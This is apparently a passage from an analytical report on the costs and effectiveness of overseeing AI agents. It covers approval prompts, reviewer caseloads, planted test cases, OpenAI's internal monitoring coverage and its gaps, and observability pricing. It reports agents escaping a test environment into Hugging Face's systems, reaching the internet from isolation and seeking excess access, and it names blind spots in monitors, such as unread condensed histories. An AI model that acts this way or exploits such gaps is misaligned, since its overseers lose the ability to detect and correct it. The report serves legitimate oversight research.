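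However, these rates probably wouldn't hold. People stopped far more requests in this test than in Anthropic's, probably in part because half of the requests were unsafe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested an intermediate case, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven and took about eight seconds per prompt.

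The three tests differ in many ways, so nobody can attribute the gap to any single difference. But people who see bad requests every minute learn to expect them, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Real deployments are more like Anthropic's test in this respect, and harm in them is probably even rarer.

### Fewer and larger decisions

If people read plans but click through prompts, an obvious remedy is to ask them less often and about more important things. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers some support for this. Its 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster when they confirmed an agent's work at chosen points along the way instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. This is evidence that such checks save time, but it doesn't show that they catch more harm.

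Yan's results are less encouraging. One group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for review, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, so seeing fewer prompts did not noticeably improve their judgment. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

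The rules did little because people mostly declined to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them as prompts. People who decided on every action individually approved 40% of the same seven actions, and those who saw only the model's ten approved 46%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected. The approval rates aren't perfectly comparable, because prompts in the rules group appeared only where somebody had chosen "ask", but the result is still a reason not to assume that fewer prompts mean better decisions.

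Yan's sessions included only about two minutes of decisions, too little to show much fatigue. In Anthropic's longer sessions, testers caught less as the prompts accumulated. Reducing the number of decisions should therefore help most where people now face dozens or hundreds a day, provided they have enough information to judge the ones that remain. A plan helps because it shows a whole sequence of actions, though the user still has to rely on the agent to follow it.

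### Caseloads for review teams

A review team's employer can limit the number of cases, set aside time for each one and measure the results, which a developer can't easily do for its users. But a reviewer doesn't know what the user wanted and can only infer it from the trace.

Sending reviewers more cases can make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose attention falls as cases accumulate, and finds that the safest system sends them only some of the risky actions. Suppose ten harmful runs are hidden among 500 suspicious ones, and the 50 most suspicious contain eight of the ten. A reviewer who sees only those 50 and recognises 80% of the harmful runs stops 6.4 on average. A reviewer who sees all 500 must recognise at least 64% of the harmful runs to do as well. If fatigue cuts that reviewer's rate to 40%, they stop only four on average.

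*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum caseload for each reviewer and level of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm should slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report also recommends giving reviewers the power to stop an agent and undo its actions. This advice is sensible, but the report doesn't measure how much it helps. Following it also costs money exactly when business is good. A firm under competitive pressure may prefer to let reviewers spend less time on each case, because customers can't see the difference.

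In the earlier cost example, the firm paid $5,800 for each harmful run it caught, assuming that reviewers recognised every harmful run they received. If they recognised only 60%, as in Yan's test, the cost would be about $9,600. At the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, it would be over $42,000. That last figure is probably far too high, because trained reviewers looking at flagged cases should do much better than testers clicking through prompts. The value of the whole system depends on the recognition rate of real review teams, but hardly anyone has published one.

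### Planting errors to measure attention

A firm can estimate what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch by planting harmful cases among the real ones. In the cost example, each reviewer handles 42 cases a day and seldom sees a real harmful one. Two planted cases a day would add about 5% to the workload, or $1,900 a day for the whole team, plus the cost of writing them. After two weeks the firm would have 1,900 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within roughly two percentage points. The planted cases would also give reviewers regular practice, which might keep them alert.

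*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A bank that plants forged passports does not learn whether its reviewers would notice an agent turning away too many applicants from one district. A firm is also more likely to plant errors that would cost it money, so the test could protect the firm better without making outsiders any safer.

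*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people. This is better than testing reviewers alone, because they can't catch what never reaches them. If automatic checks flag 83% of harmful runs for review and reviewers recognise 60% of those, the system catches only about half. The paper also proposes timing each stage from the agent's action to the flag, the review and the fix. Even a 90% catch rate does little for irreversible actions if the review happens a week later.

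Firms can spot some signs of poor review without planting test cases. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrules a system with a known error rate isn't really reviewing it. The paper also recommends recording the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's, so that a firm can tell whether reviewers are thinking independently or just agreeing.

### Sorting by severity

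Sorting cases by severity can reduce the number that people have to review. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on synthetic financial documents, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent the 243 findings rated critical to analysts and left the rest to automatic tracking, which cut the analysts' caseload 43-fold.

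Most of this reduction came from one repeated fault. The system treated every document as an invoice, and a single monitor reported the consequences 10,057 times. Grouping identical findings would have removed most of these reports without anyone having to judge their severity. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had mistakenly counted as documents. The other 23 reflected the system's own behavior.

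More seriously, the researchers had planted errors in 100 of the runs, and the monitors' findings looked the same with or without them. Sorting the findings can't reveal errors the monitors missed. No analysts reviewed the cases either, so the test measured how much less people would have to read, not whether they would catch more. Boston and colleagues argue that firms should deploy monitors early to find basic faults like these. Their evidence supports that much better than it supports relying on severity scores to catch rare harm.

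Labour costs depend partly on how well a system picks out the work that people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because one was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could pay for about a third more review.

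### What a human-in-the-loop rule buys

Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every action, and a firm's agents take 100,000 actions a month, 100 of them harmful. At eight seconds each, approvals take about 220 hours and cost $13,300 at $60 an hour. The firm would stop 14 harmful actions at the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, for nearly $1,000 each, or 60 at the rate in Yan's, for about $220 each. The lower catch rate is probably more realistic for someone who approves prompts all day. Agents also have to wait whenever nobody is there to answer.

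Having people review only irreversible actions could cost far less. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models through its API appear irreversible, which would be 800 out of 100,000 actions a month. If a person spent 33 seconds on each of the 800, with the evidence assembled as in Hossain and colleagues' best display, the review would cost about $440 a month. If it stopped one harmful action a month, it would cost less per catch than having people approve every action at the rate in Anthropic's experiment. If it stopped three, it would also cost less per catch than at Yan's rate. Automated checks would have to cover the other 99.2% of actions.

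Developers are already moving away from having people approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue is a core weakness of human approval, while Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action. These companies have an interest in selling agents that run without interruption, but the experiments mostly support them on this point. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

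A permission prompt costs the developer almost nothing because the user does the work, and the developer can later point out that the user agreed. A rule that lets developers comply by using prompts therefore shifts both the work and the blame onto users while adding little safety. Auto mode uses computing power that the developer must pay for, but Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive anyway. The funding view relies on savings of this kind, and the experiment partly answers the worry that firms would be removing a useful human safeguard to get them.

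Human review remains valuable when the right answer depends on what someone wanted. If it is unclear whether an instruction to "clean up" includes deleting old records, the user can answer in seconds, while extra computing can't reliably resolve the question. A rule could reserve human approval for such questions and for irreversible actions, and require firms to report how many planted test cases their reviewers catch at normal workloads.

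## What AI developers report from monitoring agents in use

AI developers also use agents in their own work, mostly to write code, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results from monitoring them. These reports come from real work at its actual volume, which controlled tests can't reproduce, but the companies choose what to count and what to publish.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The company said its monitor covered 99.9% of this traffic and had examined tens of millions of runs. By then the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, which read the full trace after each session. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, the trace included the agent's written reasoning, and the monitor ran at its highest reasoning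 setting. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

A thousand alerts in 150 days is about seven a day. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, the agents completed 130,000 to 600,000 runs a day, and the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 runs. In the earlier cost example, reviewers received one harmless run in 250. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's count excludes low-severity alerts and doesn't separate real alerts from false ones.

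OpenAI didn't publish the cost. At the 10 cents per trace assumed earlier, model reading would cost $13,000 to $60,000 a day, and probably more at the highest reasoning setting. Seven human reviews of ten minutes each would cost $70, a tiny fraction of the cost of model reading, whereas in the earlier example human review cost eight times as much as model reading. OpenAI seems to have used models to do a great deal of the reading so that people would have very little to review.

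OpenAI's account also gave no miss rate. The only check it described was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The sample may also be small. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 10%, even assuming the reported cases were representative.

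Zero alerts at the highest level are hard to interpret without the monitor's miss rate. A monitor that misses half of all severe cases would have a one-in-eight chance of missing three out of three. The result does suggest that severe misbehaviour of a kind the monitor recognises was very rare across the tens of millions of runs.

### Can a model monitor itself?

OpenAI was using its newest model to monitor agents built on similar models. If the model were scheming, meaning that it secretly pursued its own aims, it might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern, but said that several monitors read each run, including older models, and that the misbehaviour they mostly see is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to.

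The reply is fairly convincing for that kind of misbehaviour, since stronger models are usually better at spotting overreach. It is less convincing for scheming, because older models from the same company may share the newest one's blind spots. OpenAI didn't say in its account how often an older monitor flagged something that the newest one let through. If that almost never happens, the extra readings add cost but little protection.

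### An outside estimate of coverage

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two outside researchers examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them. They could read the code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring.

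Eligible traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended the monitor to read, and some of it never got there. When a run becomes long, a coding agent condenses its history to make room for more work, and the monitor skipped these events. METR estimated that this left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread between May and July. Actual coverage was therefore roughly

0.992 × 0.9 ≈ 89%.

The estimate is rough because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed for a better one. OpenAI's staff had already found the gap, and they fixed it during the researchers' visit.

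The March figure, that one run in a thousand went unread, may have been accurate when OpenAI published it, but in July the real share was about one in ten. At March's rate of seven alerts a day, the unread tenth would have contained about 60 moderate alerts over three months. It may well have contained more, because agents condense their history only in long runs, where more can go wrong.

Coverage was lower outside coding. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports an estimate that the monitor was meant to read between 75% and 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that this estimate excludes agents on an internal research service whose traffic METR couldn't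 measure. At the start of the visit, the monitor also didn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

Information shown to METR suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2% of requests, and with minor exceptions it received everything the agent had seen. METR also found security flaws in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

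OpenAI had considerable control over what became public. The researchers wrote a 61-page internal report, and METR published a brief account of it. OpenAI could redact anything in that account that it considered confidential, "in its sole discretion", and METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI removed. The unflattering findings in the account are therefore quite credible, because OpenAI could have tried to keep them out, but the absence of worse findings is much weaker evidence that there were none.

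### The expanded system

OpenAI's newer account, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026), describes a monitoring system with several layers. Probes and model monitors come first. Investigative agents then examine transcripts together with system records, which can show what an agent's actions changed.

webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal Codex traffic, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most other work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

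| Period | Traffic counted | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2026 | Internal coding agents | 99.9%, according to OpenAI |
| May to July 2026 | Internal Codex agents | About 89%, from METR's estimates |
| Up to 21 July 2026 | Internal agents using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, with exclusions | 75–94% eligible, as METR estimated |
| October 2026 | Internal Codex agents, and training and evaluation of the strongest models | All, according to OpenAI |

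Much of the variation comes from differences in what the figures include. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This happened during an internal evaluation, so monitoring could have covered 100% of coding agents without covering the incident.

OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic, so it no longer relies only on employee reports. In a simulation of the July incident, the new system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but a real case in September is better evidence because OpenAI expanded the system after learning how the July incident had unfolded. In the September case, an agent reached the internet from an isolated environment. The monitor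 flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. One case can't establish a miss rate, but it shows that the full process from alert to human review can work quickly.

Evaluators have found that newer models are more likely to suspect they are being tested, which makes evidence from real use more important. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats monitoring of internal use as a source of evidence alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. The value of this evidence depends on whether the monitor detects what the models do.

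### What other developers disclose

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they monitored their agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the monitoring systems in use caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses. METR also found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so a monitor that reads this reasoning is likely to be useful.

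This shows that some monitoring existed inside the four companies and caught real misbehaviour, but outsiders can't use it to rank the companies on coverage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions.

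Companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information, so the public can't know whether the four companies that finished were the only ones that began. But companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

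The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, looked at nine companies for its summer 2026 index. It found no public plan for monitoring internal use at five of them: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The index covers evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI's expansion.

The other four differ in how firmly they commit. OpenAI described a monitoring system that is already running. Anthropic promised an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, tied to a threshold for automated research. Google DeepMind said it would add safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable without them. Meta promised to report on the risks of internal use, drawing on monitoring. No company scored above D+ in the index's wider category of existential safety, which also covers strategy and research.

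A company without a public plan may still monitor its agents. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and analyses every interaction for abnormal activity. If that is accurate, its coverage could be as broad as OpenAI's. Although the index is a good record of what companies will commit to in public, it is a poor measure of how well they monitor their agents.

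*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about reviewing their internal agents' work afterwards, and that neither has published enough for outsiders to judge how well it works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged case before anyone sees it. What matters is the share of harmful runs that people end up acting on:

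**share caught = coverage × share sent to review × share escalated by reviewers**

If coverage is 89%, and we assume for illustration that 80% of the covered harmful runs are sent to review and 60% of those are escalated, the system catches 43% of harmful runs. A company that published only one of these percentages could look much safer than it is. The paper recommends that companies report all three, along with the delay before detection, and test with synthetic attacks that resemble real ones.

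Voluntary disclosure can prove that a monitor exists and has caught something. It can also show that monitoring is affordable, at least for the company doing it. OpenAI's reading of tens of millions of runs makes it hard to argue that full coverage is impossible. But a company's own figures can't prove that its monitor missed little, and they can't be used to judge companies that publish nothing.

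In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports from the previous six months. Outsiders can't tell how typical those six are. At March's rate, the coding monitor alone would have raised about 1,200 moderate alerts in that time, though many would presumably have been minor or false, and OpenAI had no reason to publish them all.

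Independent checks could help with this. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as whether monitors cover every internal use and would detect agents running without permission. Apollo Research, which is developing the approach, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. METR's visit is a good argument for such checks, since it produced a coverage estimate that nobody could have worked out from OpenAI's March account. The evaluators would need the right to publish unfavourable findings.

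### Monitoring customers' agents

Developers check paying customers' traffic in different ways. Anthropic screens it for weapons-related content, Google uses probes to detect cyberattacks, and some coding products have checks called auto mode and Auto-review. Developers also investigate abuse after it happens, and according to the index, OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted.

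These customers are better protected in one respect than OpenAI's staff were by the monitor described in March, because Auto mode and Auto-review can block an action, while that monitor could only report it afterwards. But that monitor read whole runs. A firm that builds its own agent on a developer's API may get only the topic screens unless it adds its own monitoring.

Developers also monitor internal use mainly to catch a model doing something its user didn't want, while much of their screening of customers' traffic is meant to catch users who want something harmful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes close monitoring of behaviour for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment "at scale" for external use. Both kinds of monitoring could miss the bank's agent that sends a credit file to a stranger, because no user has asked for anything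 dangerous and the developer may have nobody reading the trace.

OpenAI's October expansion covers only selected external deployments. There appears to be no public figure for the share of customers' agent runs that any developer reads in full, so there is nothing to compare with the 99.9% or the 89%.

Internal use doesn't always get stronger safeguards than customers' traffic, although the coverage figures suggest it does. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the July evaluation to measure its models' full capabilities, which left the evaluation less protected than customers' traffic. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that safeguards it uses in production would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

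At the rate given earlier, Google's API alone handles about 46 trillion tokens a day, so having a large model read every customer's trace would cost $46m a day at $1 per million tokens. The real bill would be much lower, because a monitor can skip the history that agents resend at every step. If a cheap screen sent only 5% of the traffic to the large model, reading it would cost at most $2.3m a day, plus the cost of the screen.

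Human review would probably be a smaller obstacle. If only one in 20,000 runs of customers' agents raised a moderate alert, a million runs a day would produce 50 alerts, which would take about eight hours to review at ten minutes each. Customers' work is more varied than OpenAI's, so the real number of alerts could be several times higher, but reviewing them would still take far fewer people than the 95 reviewers in the earlier cost example.

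Little is known about how many people do this work. METR interviewed about a dozen staff from research, engineering and security, but that figure isn't the number of reviewers. The September response suggests that OpenAI had someone on call. Keeping one person available at every hour takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff allowing for holidays, even if they have only seven alerts a day to read. For a small developer, this coverage could cost more than the reviews themselves. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

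Economic theory predicts that firms will monitor more closely where they bear the loss, and reading all traces from internal agents fits that prediction. An agent misbehaving in OpenAI's research systems can damage OpenAI, while much of the harm from a customer's agent falls on the customer or on third parties. Customers' data-retention terms could produce the same pattern, though, by preventing developers from keeping traces long enough to read them. Developers could test this by publishing the share of traces they monitor for customers who agree to have them read. If that share is still low, privacy isn't the main reason for the difference.

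## Prices, company accounts and surveys on who pays now

Developers pay for automated checks that make their agents easier to sell. Deployers pay for observability software, mainly to find faults and control costs, and for staff who review what agents do. Some of this money also buys harm monitoring, but the sellers' accounts don't show how much.

### Anthropic's free check

Claude Code's auto mode uses extra tokens because a second model checks the agent's actions. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for those tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions, so subscription fees now have to cover the cost of the check.

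Anthropic also planned, within about a month, to stop charging Enterprise customers and businesses that use its models through its API or a cloud company. Its update of 22 October doesn't mention charges, so it doesn't confirm that this happened. In the same update, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes their default, so that change was running late.

The free check supports the funding view because Anthropic has a commercial reason to pay for it. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for hours, and Anthropic says this makes its models for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to use. Charging for the check would also have made it more expensive than having no check, which many users were already close to choosing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell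 commands run without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. Auto mode ignores rules that broad.

Anthropic also uses auto mode internally and describes three actions that auto mode blocked. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site, another tried to shut down work on hundreds of AI chips, and a third tried to give itself far more access than its task required. All three actions would mainly have hurt Anthropic. If 300 chips each cost $3 an hour, losing a day's work on them would cost about $22,000, so preventing a few such losses could pay for a lot of checking.

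### The 25% gain in output

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the mode causes this increase, it is probably worth many times its cost, but part of the difference may arise because customers who already submitted more changes were more likely to choose it.

Engineers who use auto mode may submit more changes than their colleagues even if the mode has no effect. Suppose half of a company's engineers submit ten changes a week and the other half submit eight, and the busier half switch to auto mode because they lose the most time to approval prompts. Auto mode users will then submit 25% more changes than everyone else. The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of output, because an agent can split one piece of work into several submissions.

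Anthropic may be able to tell whether auto mode raises output or whether the customers who choose it would have produced more anyway. In August it made auto mode the default for Team customers, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If Team customers' output then rose faster than Enterprise customers', the new default would be a likely cause. A trial that assigned the default at random would give stronger evidence.

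Even a very small effect would cover the cost of the check, though. Suppose an engineer costs $800 a working day and uses $20 of agent time, and the check adds 5% to the agent bill, or $1. If selection explained 99% of the reported gain, the remaining gain would be 0.25% of the engineer's output, which is still worth $2.

The comparison is less favourable for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts. They would save the time anyway, so the check only gives them protection from harm. This may be why Anthropic had to make it free.

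At the payroll company Gusto, the monitor refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic also cites this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that number. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured earlier, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

### What deployers pay

Datadog, a large seller of observability software, charges for agent monitoring by the model call. The first 40,000 calls a month are free. After that, Datadog charges $160 a month for 100,000 calls on an annual contract, or 0.16 cents per call. It keeps the traces for 15 days and doesn't charge extra for long prompts or for recording an agent's tool calls.

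For ordinary software, Datadog charges $1.70 to keep a million steps of a trace searchable for 15 days. It charges $1,600 to monitor a million model calls, over 900 times as much. The higher price also covers automatic evaluations and scans for sensitive data, but storage can't explain a gap that large. Datadog evidently expects customers to pay a lot to see what their agents are doing.

Microsoft charges by the person for Agent 365, which tracks a company's agents and controls what they can access. Each licence covers someone who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses agents to work on their behalf. The price is $15 per person per month, with no fixed cap on the number of agents, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). Microsoft assigned licences to the agents themselves during the trial period but switched to assigning them to people when the product launched in May, according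 to Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026).

General logging services charge by volume. Dynatrace, a competitor of Datadog, charges $0.20 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) to collect and process logs, according to its *Pricing you can trust*.

The table applies these prices and Amazon's to the firm in the earlier cost example, which makes a million runs a day at $1 each. It assumes that each run makes 20 model calls and produces 0.4 MB of text, and that 10,000 employees need a Microsoft licence.

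| Product | Charging unit | List price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog agent monitoring | Model call | $160 per 100,000 | $32,000 |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Person | $15 per month | $5,000 |
| Amazon log collection | Gigabyte | $0.50 | $200 |
| Dynatrace log collection | Gibibyte | $0.20 | $75 |

These products do different jobs, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value, and a customer this large would negotiate a discount. Datadog's price would add 3.2% to the agents' running cost, which seems reasonable for runs that cost a dollar, or five cents per model call. The same monitoring would add 32% to the running cost of a simple chatbot whose calls cost half a cent each.

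The unit a vendor charges by also affects how much a firm monitors. A firm that pays by the call can save $28,800 a day by sending Datadog only a tenth of its calls. Keeping only a tenth of the traces in raw storage would save about $50. So firms that sample to save money may be responding more to the vendor's price than to the cost of storing data.

A firm that pays Microsoft per person saves nothing by monitoring fewer runs. Microsoft bears the cost of extra traffic, so it has a reason to limit how closely it checks each run. Licensing School notes that usage limits may apply.

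Datadog's customers can pay to keep traces for up to 90 days, half the minimum retention period the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. A bank that uses Datadog for such a system would therefore need to keep a second copy of its traces in cheap raw storage.

### What the sellers earn

Datadog's revenue reached $1.197 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% from a year earlier, according to Earnings Whispers' *Datadog Beat Expectations, Guides In-line* (2026), which reprints the company's results. About 4,860 customers were paying at an annual rate of at least $100,000, up from 4,060. Early in the year, Dynatrace reported quarterly revenue of $515 million, up 18%, according to Constellation Research's *Observability stands out in enterprise software wreckage*.

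These companies monitor websites, databases and servers as well as agents, and their reported results don't separate agent monitoring from the rest. Constellation Research quotes Datadog's chief executive as saying about 5,500 customers were sending the company data about their use of AI. He attributed much of Datadog's faster growth to customers outside its group of AI companies.

Datadog's own data allow a rough estimate of what agent monitoring brings in. In Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, the company counts nearly 8.4 million model calls that failed in March 2026 because the customer had exceeded a provider's rate limit. These were almost a third of all failures, and 2% of all calls failed. The number of calls was therefore about

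8.4 million ÷ ⅓ ÷ 0.02 ≈ 1.3 billion.

At 0.16 cents each, those calls would bring in about $2 million a month. The first-quarter revenue implied by Datadog (2026) averages about $335 million a month, so agent monitoring would account for about 0.6% of it. Datadog rounds the failure rate to 2%, so the true number of calls could be from about 1 billion to 1.7 billion, but the share would be below 1% throughout that range.

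This estimate could be too high, because large customers get discounts, or far too low, if the dataset leaves out many of the calls that Datadog bills for. Even if Datadog had billed for ten times as many calls, agent monitoring would have been only about 6% of its revenue in March. That share has probably grown since then, but almost all of Datadog's revenue still seems to come from other work, so its total revenue is a very poor measure of spending on agent monitoring.

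Acquisitions are also weak evidence of demand for harm monitoring. Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought Splunk, one of the largest observability companies, in 2024, before most businesses had agents to monitor. Datadog bought Adaptive ML in 2026 and wants to use its expertise in training specialised agents to build models for observability work. These deals show that buyers value companies that collect records of how software behaves.

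### What the money buys

*State of AI Engineering* draws on usage data from thousands of companies, more than a thousand of which sent records of their model calls to Datadog. Its main findings concern failures, capacity, prompt length and the use of different models, all ordinary observability topics. In February 2026, 5% of calls failed, and 60% of those failures came from exceeding rate limits.

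Such monitoring can pay for itself. Datadog found that 69% of the text its customers sent to models was standing instructions, which agents often resend with every call. Many providers charge less for repeated text if the customer arranges the prompt correctly, but only 28% of calls to models with this feature used it. Suppose a firm finds through monitoring that it could send half of those instructions at a tenth of the usual price. It would cut the cost of its input text by 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 31%, and would therefore pay an extra 3% for monitoring even if it did not care about harm.

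However, Datadog chose what to analyse and worked from metrics and metadata. It estimated token counts from the number of characters to avoid collecting sensitive text. Customers may therefore use the software to look for harm in ways the report doesn't show. Datadog also acknowledges that its customers are more serious about software performance than most companies, so other firms probably monitor less.

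Datadog estimates the cost of every model call so customers can see where their money goes, and its *Agent Observability* describes tools for comparing quality, cost and delay between versions of an agent. The product also checks for hidden instructions planted by attackers and for exposed personal data. Either check could help with the forged passport or the leaked credit file in the bank example, although Datadog's price list doesn't give their miss rates.

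Datadog launched a more specialised product, AI Guard, in 2026 to protect agents from planted instructions and poisoned data. This is clearly harm monitoring, and customers have a reason to buy it because these attacks make their own agents act against them.

Microsoft's Agent 365 also serves both purposes. It looks for agents that employees have started using without approval. A finance department can use the resulting list to find unexpected costs, and a security team can use it to start monitoring agents it didn't know about.

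Much observability software could support harm monitoring. A trace that helps an engineer find a slow database can also help an investigator find out who received a customer's credit history, if the trace includes the text. A count of failed calls is much less useful, because harmful runs often succeed at their task. Someone also has to decide to look for harm. A bank could build its own test to detect applicants whom its agent wrongly turned away, but it wouldn't need one to keep the service running or control its bill.

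### What people tell surveys

Several 2026 surveys asked companies how they monitor AI or control its cost. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell software or advice to people like the respondents.

| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in 10 countries | Observability software |
| Futurum Group | 628 enterprise IT leaders | Research and publicity, including for software vendors |
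| Bain & Company | 150 senior finance leaders at companies with revenue above $1 billion | Consulting |
| Avalara | More than 1,500 senior finance leaders in four countries | Tax software |

Splunk's survey suggests that interest in monitoring is widespread but often vague. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents called monitoring AI a priority for their organisation, while 54% had no clear business outcome tied to it. The 54% could refer to all respondents or only to those who called monitoring a priority, so between 41% and 54% of all respondents called it a priority without a clear business outcome. Calling monitoring a priority doesn't mean an organisation spends money on it.

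More surprisingly, 57% said their telemetry, the records their systems produce, had cost more than the infrastructure being monitored. This is hard to believe if it refers to total budgets. If it were generally true, companies that sell monitoring would earn about as much as companies that sell computing, but Datadog expects revenue of only about $4.5 billion for 2026, far less than any of the largest cloud companies. Respondents may have been thinking of one expensive system or one bad month.

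Some evidence suggests that money spent on observability also helps security. Gibson reports that 77% of respondents said their observability teams now work with security teams to solve problems, up from 62% in 2025. This change is more informative than the 87% figure if Splunk asked the same question of similar people in both years.

The Futurum Group found that 36% of respondents planned to spend more than $1 million on observability in 2026, and 7% planned to spend more than $5 million. Its *Futurum Research Finds Enterprise Observability Spend Surging in $1M-Plus* (2026) adds that the share of organisations spending over $1 million had doubled. Futurum presents this as companies paying to monitor agents, but the budgets cover observability for all their software. The figures are also for planned spending, and Futurum describes companies as committing the money before they use agents widely.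 For a company with $5 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.02% of sales.

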